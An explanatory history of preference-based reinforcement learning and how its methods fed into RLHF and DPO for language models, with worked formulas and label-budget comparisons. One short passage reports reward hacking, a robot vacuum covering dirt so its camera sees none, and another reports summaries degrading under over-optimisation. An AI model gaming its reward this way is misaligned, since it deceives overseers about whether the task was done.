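# Early preference-based reinforcement learning and what modern RLHF left out

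## How an agent learns from comparisons, and who first studied it

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. A judge, usually a person, picks the better of two attempts at a task, and after enough comparisons the agent should behave in a way the judge likes. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead uses a numeric reward, which somebody usually has to design in advance. Small research groups worked out most of the basic PbRL methods between about 2010 and 2016, on toy control problems, small robots and simulated patients. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn language models into chat assistants, is a later and far larger version of the same idea.

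### The decision process, with and without a reward

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function δ(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a), which attaches a number to taking action a in state s. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there.) A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

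R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and a robot receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 in three steps, its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) formalizes PbRL as a Markov decision process with preferences. It keeps the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, but replaces the reward function r with ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. ρ is a probability because judges make mistakes. The agent never observes ρ, only a finite list of the judge's answers.

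Without a reward, what counts as a solution is less obvious. Wirth and colleagues start from the idea that a good policy makes the preferred trajectory of each pair more probable than the rejected one. But a policy that satisfies one comparison may violate another, and a fallible judge can contradict earlier answers. Methods usually handle these conflicts by defining a loss for each comparison and minimising the sum. In principle, some comparisons, such as those about dangerous trajectories, could count more than others, but every method in the survey weights them equally.

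### Why drop the reward?

In the standard example, Zhao and colleagues (2009) used reinforcement learning to find chemotherapy schedules for simulated cancer patients. Two numbers describe a patient, the size of the tumour and the toxicity the patient has suffered, and the policy picks a dose each month for six months. A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and a larger tumour and higher toxicity both raise the risk of death. A standard algorithm needs numerical rewards for these outcomes, so the researchers assigned −60 to a patient's death, 15 to a cure, and 5, 0 or −5 to lesser changes. They explained the −60 by noting that overall survival is the main endpoint in most late-stage trials, which justifies a large penalty but hardly explains the exact number.

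The choice of numbers matters because the algorithm trades them against each other. Leaving the smaller rewards aside, a treatment that cures with probability 0.8 and kills with probability 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 60 = 0, the same as a treatment that changes nothing. With −30 for a death, the expected reward rises to 6, and the algorithm would favor the risky treatment. Setting the reward for death to minus infinity doesn't work either, because every policy with any risk of death would then have an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm could not distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in two.

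Computer scientists at Marburg and Darmstadt used this as their main motivating example. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues cited the −60 on the first page of *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), and Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues called it "a rather arbitrary number" in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012). Zhao and colleagues had written that the effect of changing the numbers was unclear and deserved study, so Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues overstated this somewhat when they reported that Zhao's group had noticed a strong influence on the results.

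Fürnkranz and colleagues instead tried a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. A course in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, the better course is the one with no higher peak toxicity and no larger final tumour. If each course is better on one measure, or the patient dies in both, they are incomparable and the algorithm learns nothing from the pair. The researchers trained a policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. It had a significantly lower death rate than a random policy or any of four fixed doses, and no random mixture of the fixed doses could do better on both toxicity and tumour size.

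This is decent evidence that an agent can learn something useful without a numeric reward. It doesn't show that comparisons work better than Zhao's numeric rewards, because each team tested its policies against simple dosing rules and not against the other team's policies. The comparisons also came from a formula rather than from doctors.

A different motive came from robotics. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, who worked near Paris, were interested in swarms of small, cheap robots. It is hard to write a reward for one member of a swarm, because the designer knows what the swarm should achieve but usually doesn't know what each robot should do to achieve it. For the same reason, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, which rules out inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward is inferred from an expert's performance. They pointed out in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011)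 that a judge comparing two attempts only has to know whether one comes closer to the goal than the other.

Wirth and colleagues also warn that an agent may collect the reward without doing the task, which has since become a central concern in AI safety. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt, so it covers the dirt up. Comparisons do not obviously solve this problem, because a judge watching through the same camera might also prefer the room that looks clean.

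### The loop

Most PbRL methods follow the same cycle, which is easy to see in the method of Akrour and colleagues. In one of their tests, a robot had to reach a target in a maze.

1. The robot runs two different policies, and the judge says which run was better.
2. The algorithm fits a model to that answer. With a single comparison the model is very crude.
3. The algorithm searches for a new policy that scores well under the model and also differs from the policies the judge has already seen. The robot tries out many candidates in this step without showing them to anyone.
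4. The robot demonstrates the best candidate, the judge ranks it against the earlier ones, and the cycle returns to step 2 with more data.

Each request to the judge is a query. Ranking takes fewer queries than comparing pairs, because a judge who puts ten policies in order has implicitly answered 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairwise comparisons. These researchers thought a practical method had to produce a competent policy within a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. This label budget, the number of answers a method may use, shaped most of their design. The judge's time was more valuable than the robot's, so it made sense to use a lot of robot time to save a little of the judge's.

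Some methods go through the cycle only once, on a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand, and some compare single actions or states instead of whole trajectories. Methods differ most in what the algorithm fits in step 2.

### Three things to learn, and three groups

The Paris group learned a utility function U(τ), which estimates how much the judge values a trajectory τ. U was a weighted sum of features of the robot's behaviour, and the algorithm chose the weights so that preferred policies scored higher than rejected ones by a fixed margin wherever possible. A utility function can score new behaviour without further input from the judge, which makes the silent search in step 3 possible. However, it assumes that all trajectories fit on one scale, and a search that relies on the estimate will also exploit its errors. In a follow-up, *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) studied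 how to choose the demonstrations actively.

Eyke Hüllermeier and Weiwei Cheng at Marburg, and Johannes Fürnkranz and later Christian Wirth at Darmstadt, learned a preference relation instead. Their model takes a state and two actions and predicts which action is better. With four possible doses there are six pairs of actions, so the algorithm trains six small classifiers, each of which votes for an action, and picks the action with the most votes. Cheng and colleagues presented this as a compromise between learning exact utilities, which is more than an agent needs to choose well, and predicting only the best action, which does not show which alternatives are worth exploring. A relation also allows for incomparable pairs, as in the cancer example. However, it does not yield a score for a whole trajectory, and in the 2012 version each comparison provided information about only one pair of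 actions in one state. Wirth and Fürnkranz later loosened that restriction.

The third possibility is to learn the policy directly, without first building a model of the judge's preferences. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University did this with Bayesian statistics in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). The judge sees short runs of two policies starting from the same state. The algorithm assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind and maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over what that policy might be given the answers so far. A candidate policy gains probability when its own runs resemble the ones the judge preferred. This tracks uncertainty in a principled way, but it requires a measure of distance between trajectories, and as Wirth and colleagues note, a meaningful one is hard to define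 in many domains. The experiments also relied on a simulated judge who answered from a known target policy.

As late as 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz complained in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the field had no common definition of a preference and no consensus about the underlying decision process.

They could also draw on older work from outside reinforcement learning. Craig Boutilier and Paolo Viappiani had studied preference elicitation, which concerns the questions a recommender system should ask to find out what a user wants. Eric Brochu had worked on interactive optimisation, in which a person adjusts something like the look of a material in computer graphics by repeatedly choosing between images. These problems don't involve an agent that has to discover how its environment works, but they raise much the same question of what to ask next when a person has limited patience.

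### From a comparison to a number

RLHF took the utility route. To get from comparisons to utilities it needs an assumption about how a judge's answers depend on them, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It sets the probability that the judge prefers A to B at

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

Suppose A has utility 2 and B has utility 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the judge should pick A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. Utilities of 102 and 101 also give 0.73 because the formula uses only the difference, so we cannot learn an absolute level of quality from comparisons.

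The algorithm learns the utilities by adjusting them to make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −ln P for each answer. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, so the algorithm makes a larger correction to the two scores when the judge picks B.

The Bradley–Terry formula is very common now, but it was not standard in early preference-based reinforcement learning. Wirth and colleagues list seven loss and likelihood functions for fitting utilities, and they give the plain Bradley–Terry form only for the 2017 work of Paul Christiano and colleagues, who brought the method to deep networks. The earlier papers most often used a margin penalty like the Paris group's.

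The classic RLHF recipe for language models has three stages, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on roughly ten thousand example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model is a neural network that assigns each answer a single number, and InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. In the terms of this section, the language model is the policy, the reward model is the utility function, and a prompt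 with its complete answer is usually a trajectory of one step. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training.

### Was anything forgotten?

Accounts of where RLHF came from differ. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace it to PbRL, which they say the Paris paper and the Marburg–Darmstadt paper introduced independently in 2011. Lambert starts his short history with TAMER, an earlier system in which people scored an agent's actions, then turns to Christiano's work and refers readers to surveys for the rest. He says he focused on the work that led to ChatGPT, so his omission of the 2011 papers is weak evidence that they were forgotten. Two of the early PbRL researchers also helped write later surveys, Akrour the 2017 one and Hüllermeier the 2023 one.

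Still, the three-stage recipe leaves out much of what the early groups built. It has no posterior over what the judge wants, no way to treat answers as incomparable, and no step in which the algorithm chooses the most useful comparison to request. Researchers may have known about these techniques and postponed them, found something better, reinvented them later under other names, or forgotten them. Each technique has to be examined separately to determine which of these happened and what was lost.

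## How the method reached deep networks and language models

On the standard test problems of the mid-2010s, a good PbRL method found an optimal policy after 5 to 40 comparisons, according to Wirth and colleagues. A few years later, OpenAI collected rankings for 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT. These numbers come from very different problems, so the increase does not show that the methods became less efficient. The early methods also had limits that more comparisons would not have fixed.

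### What limited the early methods

The test problems were tasks such as swinging up a pendulum or getting an underpowered car up a hill, where a few numbers describe the whole situation. Most methods also relied on a short list of features that the researcher chose in advance. Wirth and colleagues considered this a serious obstacle to harder tasks, because choosing good features takes expert knowledge and in many domains a short list is not enough. Methods that searched directly over policies could typically handle fewer than 100 parameters, whereas the language model that OpenAI tuned in 2019 had 774 million.

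Most experiments also used a simulated judge, a program that labeled as preferred whichever trajectory earned more of the task's ordinary numeric reward. This made the experiments easy to repeat, but it did not show whether the method would work with a human judge.

Harder problems took far more comparisons even then. Wirth and Fürnkranz trained a chess program on preferences they derived from expert annotations in game databases, which mark moves as very good, dubious or losing. The best results required 2.12 million preferences, although the utility function had only 15 features. Using so many was feasible because the annotations already existed.

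The figure of 5 to 40 is also rough. Researchers set up the same test problem with different features, noise levels and permitted actions, so Wirth and colleagues warned that results from different papers were usually not comparable.

### Short clips and a neural reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind got rid of the hand-made features. They wanted to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Their reward model was a neural network that predicted a reward for each step from raw observations, which in the Atari games were four consecutive screen images.

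Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the agent's behaviour and showed some of them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie or answered "can't tell".
3. The reward model trained on the answers collected so far.

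To predict which clip a person would prefer, the system added up the reward model's predicted rewards over each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the sums are 3 and 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the person prefers the first clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this to 0.84. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and the system discarded "can't tell" answers.

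The results were good but uneven. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent improved on most games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. People watched only about half a percent of the training for each Atari game, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps and a run has 50 million.

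The team also trained behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The human evidence is limited in places, because each result that used human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the new behaviours and two of the robot tasks.

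### What the ablations found

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, using simulated answers. Collecting every comparison at the start of training worked badly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and played endless rallies. On the robot tasks, single frames were much less informative than clips, and training the reward model on comparisons worked much better than training it on each clip's true numeric score, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

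The rule for choosing which pairs to show people was the part of the system closest to the early work, and one of the weaker parts. The system trained three reward models on different random samples of people's answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three models disagreed most. Choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks.

Christiano and colleagues called this criterion a crude approximation. Ideally, they wrote, the system would choose queries by their expected value of information, which is roughly how much the agent's behaviour should improve once it has the answer. They cited the Paris group's *APRIL* for the idea but left it "to future work to explore this direction further". So the people who scaled up the method in 2017 knew about the technique and postponed it. Other researchers have since tested more careful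 criteria on neural reward models.

Christiano and his colleagues also acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Wilson's. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of states, and the judge watched whole trajectories. Christiano's method used about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time, because people could judge a short clip in three to five seconds. His group doubted whether Wilson's Bayesian method would extend to complex tasks or work with real people. Wilson's group had assumed that the experimenter could restart the environment from any state, so that both runs began in the same place. Christiano's clips usually began in different places, which makes it harder to tell whether a person prefers the behaviour or the starting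 situation.

A footnote on costs helps explain the priorities of Christiano and colleagues. One Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as human labor. That argument is reasonable for untrained contractors comparing video clips, but much weaker for a doctor comparing courses of treatment, the sort of judge the Marburg and Darmstadt researchers had in mind.

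### From games to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Ziegler's team kept the neural reward model and the reinforcement learning stage, but started from GPT-2, a language model that could already write fluent English, whereas Christiano's agents had started with random behaviour. They also built the reward model from GPT-2.

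In one set of tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 choices, people preferred the tuned model to the original 86 to 88% of the time, and 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. The researchers suggested that learning a style takes little data because a pretrained model can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. If so, pretraining reduced the need for preference data, much as hand-made features had for the early groups.

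Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source when summarising Reddit posts, and 98% when summarising news articles. People liked these summaries, possibly because copying is an easy way to be accurate and is quick to check.

Ziegler and colleagues also used the drift penalty that is now part of the standard recipe. With it, the language model receives the reward

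R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the original one. On news articles β was 0.1, so an answer that had become ten times as likely as before lost 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 points, on a scale where the original model's answers had a standard deviation of 1. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In a test without it, the model produced strings of cheerful nonsense such as "easily easily easily!"

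The Paris group had done almost the opposite. It favoured policies unlike those the judge had already seen, because it needed variety to learn what the judge wanted. Ziegler's team already had a model that behaved sensibly and mainly wanted to avoid making it worse.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" dropped the three reward models and the disagreement criterion. It used one reward model and asked people about ordinary samples from the language model. The paper gives no reason for the change, but it describes how hard it was to collect answers while the model was training. A bug in any component stopped the whole run, and by the time a careless labeler was identified, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The paper recommends collecting answers in batches and notes that batches suit active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples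 to label. The techniques it lists all come from general machine learning rather than preference-based reinforcement learning.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to batches but describe no active learning. They went back to comparing pairs, collecting 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. The method worked much better this time. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. But when the researchers optimised too hard against a reward model, the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

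A measurement by Stiennon and colleagues may help explain why nobody hurried to improve the queries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. A query criterion that made every comparison worth two ordinary ones would therefore have gained about one point, less than doubling the model's size did. These figures come from only one task, and Stiennon and colleagues didn't draw this conclusion. They also leave out labeling time, and the training set took thousands of hours to label.

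Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used nearly the same procedure for InstructGPT but applied it to a wide range of customer requests. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking, like those of the Paris group, contains many pairwise comparisons (36 for nine answers), but these overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and giving every prompt the same total weight.

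Most of the comparisons were of answers from models trained only on example answers, and a smaller share were of answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. Even so, contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Label budgets

These budgets count different things, so only the large differences mean much.

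| Work | Task | Who judged | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early methods, as surveyed by Wirth and colleagues | Pendulum, mountain car and similar problems | Mostly simulated judges | 5–40 comparisons |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz | Chess | Annotators of published games | 2.12 million derived preferences |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | Mostly contractors | 700 comparisons per task |
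| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 comparisons per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Style of a text | Paid labelers | 5,000 choices among four |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | Paid labelers | 60,000 choices among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Paid labelers | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General requests | About 40 contractors | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |

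The last row would contain about 200,000 pairs if every InstructGPT prompt had four ranked answers, and about 1.2 million if every prompt had nine.

There is no good like-for-like comparison between the early and the deep methods. Christiano and colleagues included a simple pendulum task as typical of earlier work, but they tried no fewer than 350 comparisons on their robot tasks, so we don't know whether their method would have worked with 40. We also don't know how the early methods would have done on Atari, where nobody had a short list of features to give them.

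### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. They kept the Bradley–Terry model and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their method, usually called DPO, begins with a formula that Ziegler's team had used to check how close their policies were to the best possible one. For a known reward r, the best policy under the penalty is

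π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is hard to use directly, because calculating Z(x) means summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. The difference therefore depends on how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Suppose β is 1, and the policy has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The rewards then differ by ln 2 − ln ½ ≈ 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the judge prefers A with probability 0.8. DPO adjusts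 the language model until predictions like this fit the judge's actual choices as well as possible, so it needs no separate reward model.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and it was much simpler to run. Like the method Wilson's group introduced in 2012, it learns the policy directly. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that hardly anyone used this approach for a long time before language models revived interest in it. Unlike Wilson's method, DPO finds a single best-fitting policy rather than a posterior over policies, and its standard version trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it cannot select new queries.

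This is still the textbook account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes preference tuning first as a Bradley–Terry reward model with a drift penalty, then as DPO.

### Akrour's list of concessions

In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024), who did his doctorate with the Paris group, listed three concessions that Christiano and colleagues made to bring PbRL to deep networks.

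- **The system no longer creates behaviour in order to ask about it.** It picks clips from what the agent happened to do while pursuing reward, and these may be too much alike.
- **Three neural networks stand in for a posterior.** Akrour questions whether the differences between them capture the real uncertainty about the reward.
- **The query criterion looks only for disagreement.** It may waste questions on behaviour that is clearly bad, since an agent doesn't need an accurate reward everywhere to find the best policy.

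Akrour's list is mostly fair. He says the three networks trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting points, but each trained on its own random sample of the answers, which should make their disagreement somewhat more informative than he suggests. In the later language-model work, Ziegler's team went further than his list and dropped both the three networks and the criterion that depended on them.

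Akrour wants to use PbRL to give farmers personal advice on when to plant, water and fertilise, and he thinks that the 500 or more answers that deep methods need are likely too many for this. Christiano's team split the answering among several contractors, which is fine for Pong, where everyone wants the same thing, but doesn't help a farmer whose preferences differ from the neighbours'.

He also acknowledges that the older approach is hard to scale. The best query criteria require the agent to find the behaviour most worth asking about, which can mean solving a new reinforcement learning problem before every question. This takes little time on a small task, but deep reinforcement learning can take hours or days and sometimes fails. At one day per run, even 40 questions would take more than a month, unless each run could build on the last. The posterior is also hard to compute. Early methods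 usually approximated it by drawing many random samples, which Wirth and colleagues said took a lot of computation even for small utility functions. They expected Gaussian processes, another Bayesian technique, to work poorly with complex policies.

These are good reasons to expect trouble, but none of the four OpenAI papers reports an attempt to maintain a full posterior over rewards. The computation required may also have discouraged ensembles of reward models once each one was a large language model. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with only 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training larger ones could be unstable.

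### Who cites whom

OpenAI's papers largely stopped citing the early work within about two years. Christiano and colleagues began their discussion of related work by citing ten earlier papers, including ones from Paris, Darmstadt and Oregon. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still cited the 2012 paper by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned "a long history" of learning from people through interaction but cited nothing by Akrour, Fürnkranz, Wilson or Wirth. Ouyang and colleagues began the history of RLHF with Christiano's work on robots and Atari games.

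The OpenAI researchers must have heard of the early work, because Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers. They probably cited the nearest earlier version of their own method, as most researchers do. This may have affected readers more, since someone who learned about RLHF from the InstructGPT paper would have had to follow the references back to 2017 to find the earlier groups.

Researchers in different fields also traced their work to different sources. Stiennon and colleagues traced reward modelling to research on ranking search results, including a 2002 paper by Thorsten Joachims. Wirth and colleagues cite the same paper for the kind of algorithm that the Paris group used to fit its utility function, so the two lines of work had a common source even where they no longer cited each other. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces RLHF further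 back, to philosophy, behavioural economics and optimal control theory, and attributes many of its open questions to unresolved tensions between these fields' assumptions. Lambert gives much the same history, which supports the general idea that separate communities were involved but does little to explain why particular PbRL techniques disappeared.

The names RLHF and PbRL made the separation worse. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the term RLHF appeared around 2021 as another name for learning from relative feedback, but people came to associate it with reward models and deep networks, and PbRL with learning a policy directly in more traditional settings. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues defined PbRL as learning a policy directly, which would exclude the Paris group's utility functions.

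However, the early work never vanished from the academic literature. Rafailov and colleagues discussed PbRL in their paper on DPO, although they described its methods as generally estimating a scoring function first, which leaves out Wilson's method. Some researchers who discuss PbRL, in turn, give language models less attention. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on control tasks and treat language models as secondary, and Akrour told his audience that PbRL and RLHF were the same thing before setting language models aside.

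## Comparing whole policies

Christiano's team asked people about clips of a second or two. Several early methods instead compared two policies as a whole, since the goal was to find a good policy. A policy is usually just a list of numbers, so a judge can only assess it by watching it run. Ranking policies therefore requires choosing how to describe a run and how many runs to use. The Paris group fitted a utility function to ranked runs, while Róbert Busa-Fekete and others at Marburg counted how often each policy's runs won.

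### Preference-based Policy Learning

Akrour and colleagues used a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors, whose policy was a neural network with 121 weights. Networks with random weights mostly produce dull behaviour that is hard to rank, so the algorithm first generated a batch of them and showed the judge the one with the most varied sensor readings and the one that differed most from that first pick. It then began the usual loop of demonstrating, ranking, fitting and searching, and the judge placed each new run in a ranking of all the earlier ones.

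To fit the utility function, the algorithm uses a ranking support vector machine. Let μ be a list of numbers that describes a run. The utility is a weighted sum, J(μ) = w · μ, and the algorithm chooses the weights w to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

for every pair in which the judge ranked run i above run j. Ideally each preferred run scores at least 1 more than the other. Where that is impossible, ξᵢⱼ measures the shortfall, and the constant C sets how much a shortfall costs. The first term keeps the weights small.

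To find the next policy to demonstrate, the robot makes seven random variations of the best policy it has, tries them all and keeps the best. It does this ten times in the maze task, so it makes 70 runs that nobody watches for each one the judge sees. It scores each candidate by

F(μ) = J(μ) + α E(μ),

where E is a diversity bonus. To calculate the bonus, the algorithm compares the candidate with each earlier policy. If the candidate visits a situations that the earlier policy did not, the earlier policy visits b that the candidate did not, and they share c, the difference between them is (a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c)). This is −1 when both visit exactly the same situations and at least 2 when they share none. E is the difference from the most similar earlier policy. The robot needs the bonus because the fitted weights are zero for any situation that no demonstration has reached, so the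 utility alone gives it no reason to discover anything. The factor α rises after a demonstration that improves on the earlier ones and falls after one that doesn't.

In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues described the judge's task as comparing each new run only with the best earlier one. For 39 runs, this takes 38 comparisons, while a complete ranking can take up to 171, even if the judge halves the list of possible positions each time.

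### Why the utility depended on behaviour

Akrour and colleagues argued against using the policy's 121 weights as the utility function's input because the judge's preferences concern behaviour, and behaviour can change abruptly with the weights. A tiny adjustment may make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and spend the rest of the run somewhere else. Different policies can also behave identically. In a 4 × 4 grid world that the group used as a first test, the 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible policies have only 6,334 distinct behavioural descriptions.

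The robot built the description μ from its own log. At each time step it recorded its sensor and motor values. If they were close to a group of earlier readings, the step counted towards that group, and otherwise it started a new one. The description was the fraction of time the robot spent in each group. Suppose there are only two groups, "open space" and "next to a wall". One run divides its time 70/30 between them and another 40/60. If the judge prefers the second run, the smallest weights that make its score 1 higher than the first run's are about −1.67 for open space and +1.67 for the wall. The robot can then use these weights to score any new run without being given a definition of a wall.

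The description has its own weaknesses. The number of groups can grow exponentially as the robot distinguishes readings more finely. With short-range sensors, all places far from a wall look the same. The fractions also ignore the order of events. There is no practical way to compute the weights that would produce a desired behaviour, so the robot has to try every candidate.

RLHF still judges a policy by its behaviour. The reward model takes the language model's answer as input, not its weights, but now a neural network also learns how to describe the behaviour.

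### The maze and the two robots

The maze experiment supports fitting the utility function to the robot's behaviour rather than to its network's weights. Akrour and colleagues used a program as the judge, which picked the run that came closer to the target or reached it sooner. Over 41 repetitions, the robot needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the target. The same evolutionary search without a utility function, in which the judge had to assess every candidate, needed 140. The advantage disappeared when they fitted the utility function to the network's weights instead.

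In the second experiment, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. The sensors could barely distinguish the other robot from an obstacle, and under most policies the robots just wandered. The learned utility reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold.

The method saves only the judge's time. At 70 unseen runs per demonstration, the maze robot made roughly 2,600 runs to save the judge about 100 demonstrations. That would be reasonable for a cheap robot in a safe arena, but not if each run were a treatment tried on a patient. The experiments also ran in a simulator, although the group had designed the method for robots that lack one. They show that the utility function can filter out bad policies, but because the judge was perfectly consistent, they don't show how it copes with a person's mistakes.

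The value of the diversity bonus is less clear. In the grid world, a search based only on novelty, with no input from the judge, found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, ten fewer than the full method. In the maze, the novelty-only search did worse than the search with no utility function. Novelty seems to be enough only where there are few behaviours to find.

### A race between policies

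*Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2013), by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, uses no utility function. It adapts an evolutionary method from Heidrich-Meisner and Igel's *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2009), which estimates each policy's average reward and generates new policies from the best. Busa-Fekete's team noticed that generating new policies requires only a ranking of the current ones, so comparisons could replace the rewards. They analysed the method more fully in *Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm* (2014).

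1. The algorithm creates several policies, seven in the 2014 experiments, by random variation around the best of the previous generation.
2. Each policy still in the race produces one more trajectory.
3. For each pair of policies, the algorithm compares every trajectory of one with every trajectory of the other and records the share that each policy wins. An incomparable pair counts as half a win for each.
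4. It calculates a confidence interval for each share. If the whole interval lies above one half, the first policy has beaten the second.
5. A policy that is almost certainly in the top three gets a place as a parent, and one that almost certainly isn't drops out. The others return to step 2 until the race is decided or they reach a limit on runs.

The algorithm ranks policies by how many rivals they beat, because A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A. (A later section deals with such cycles.)

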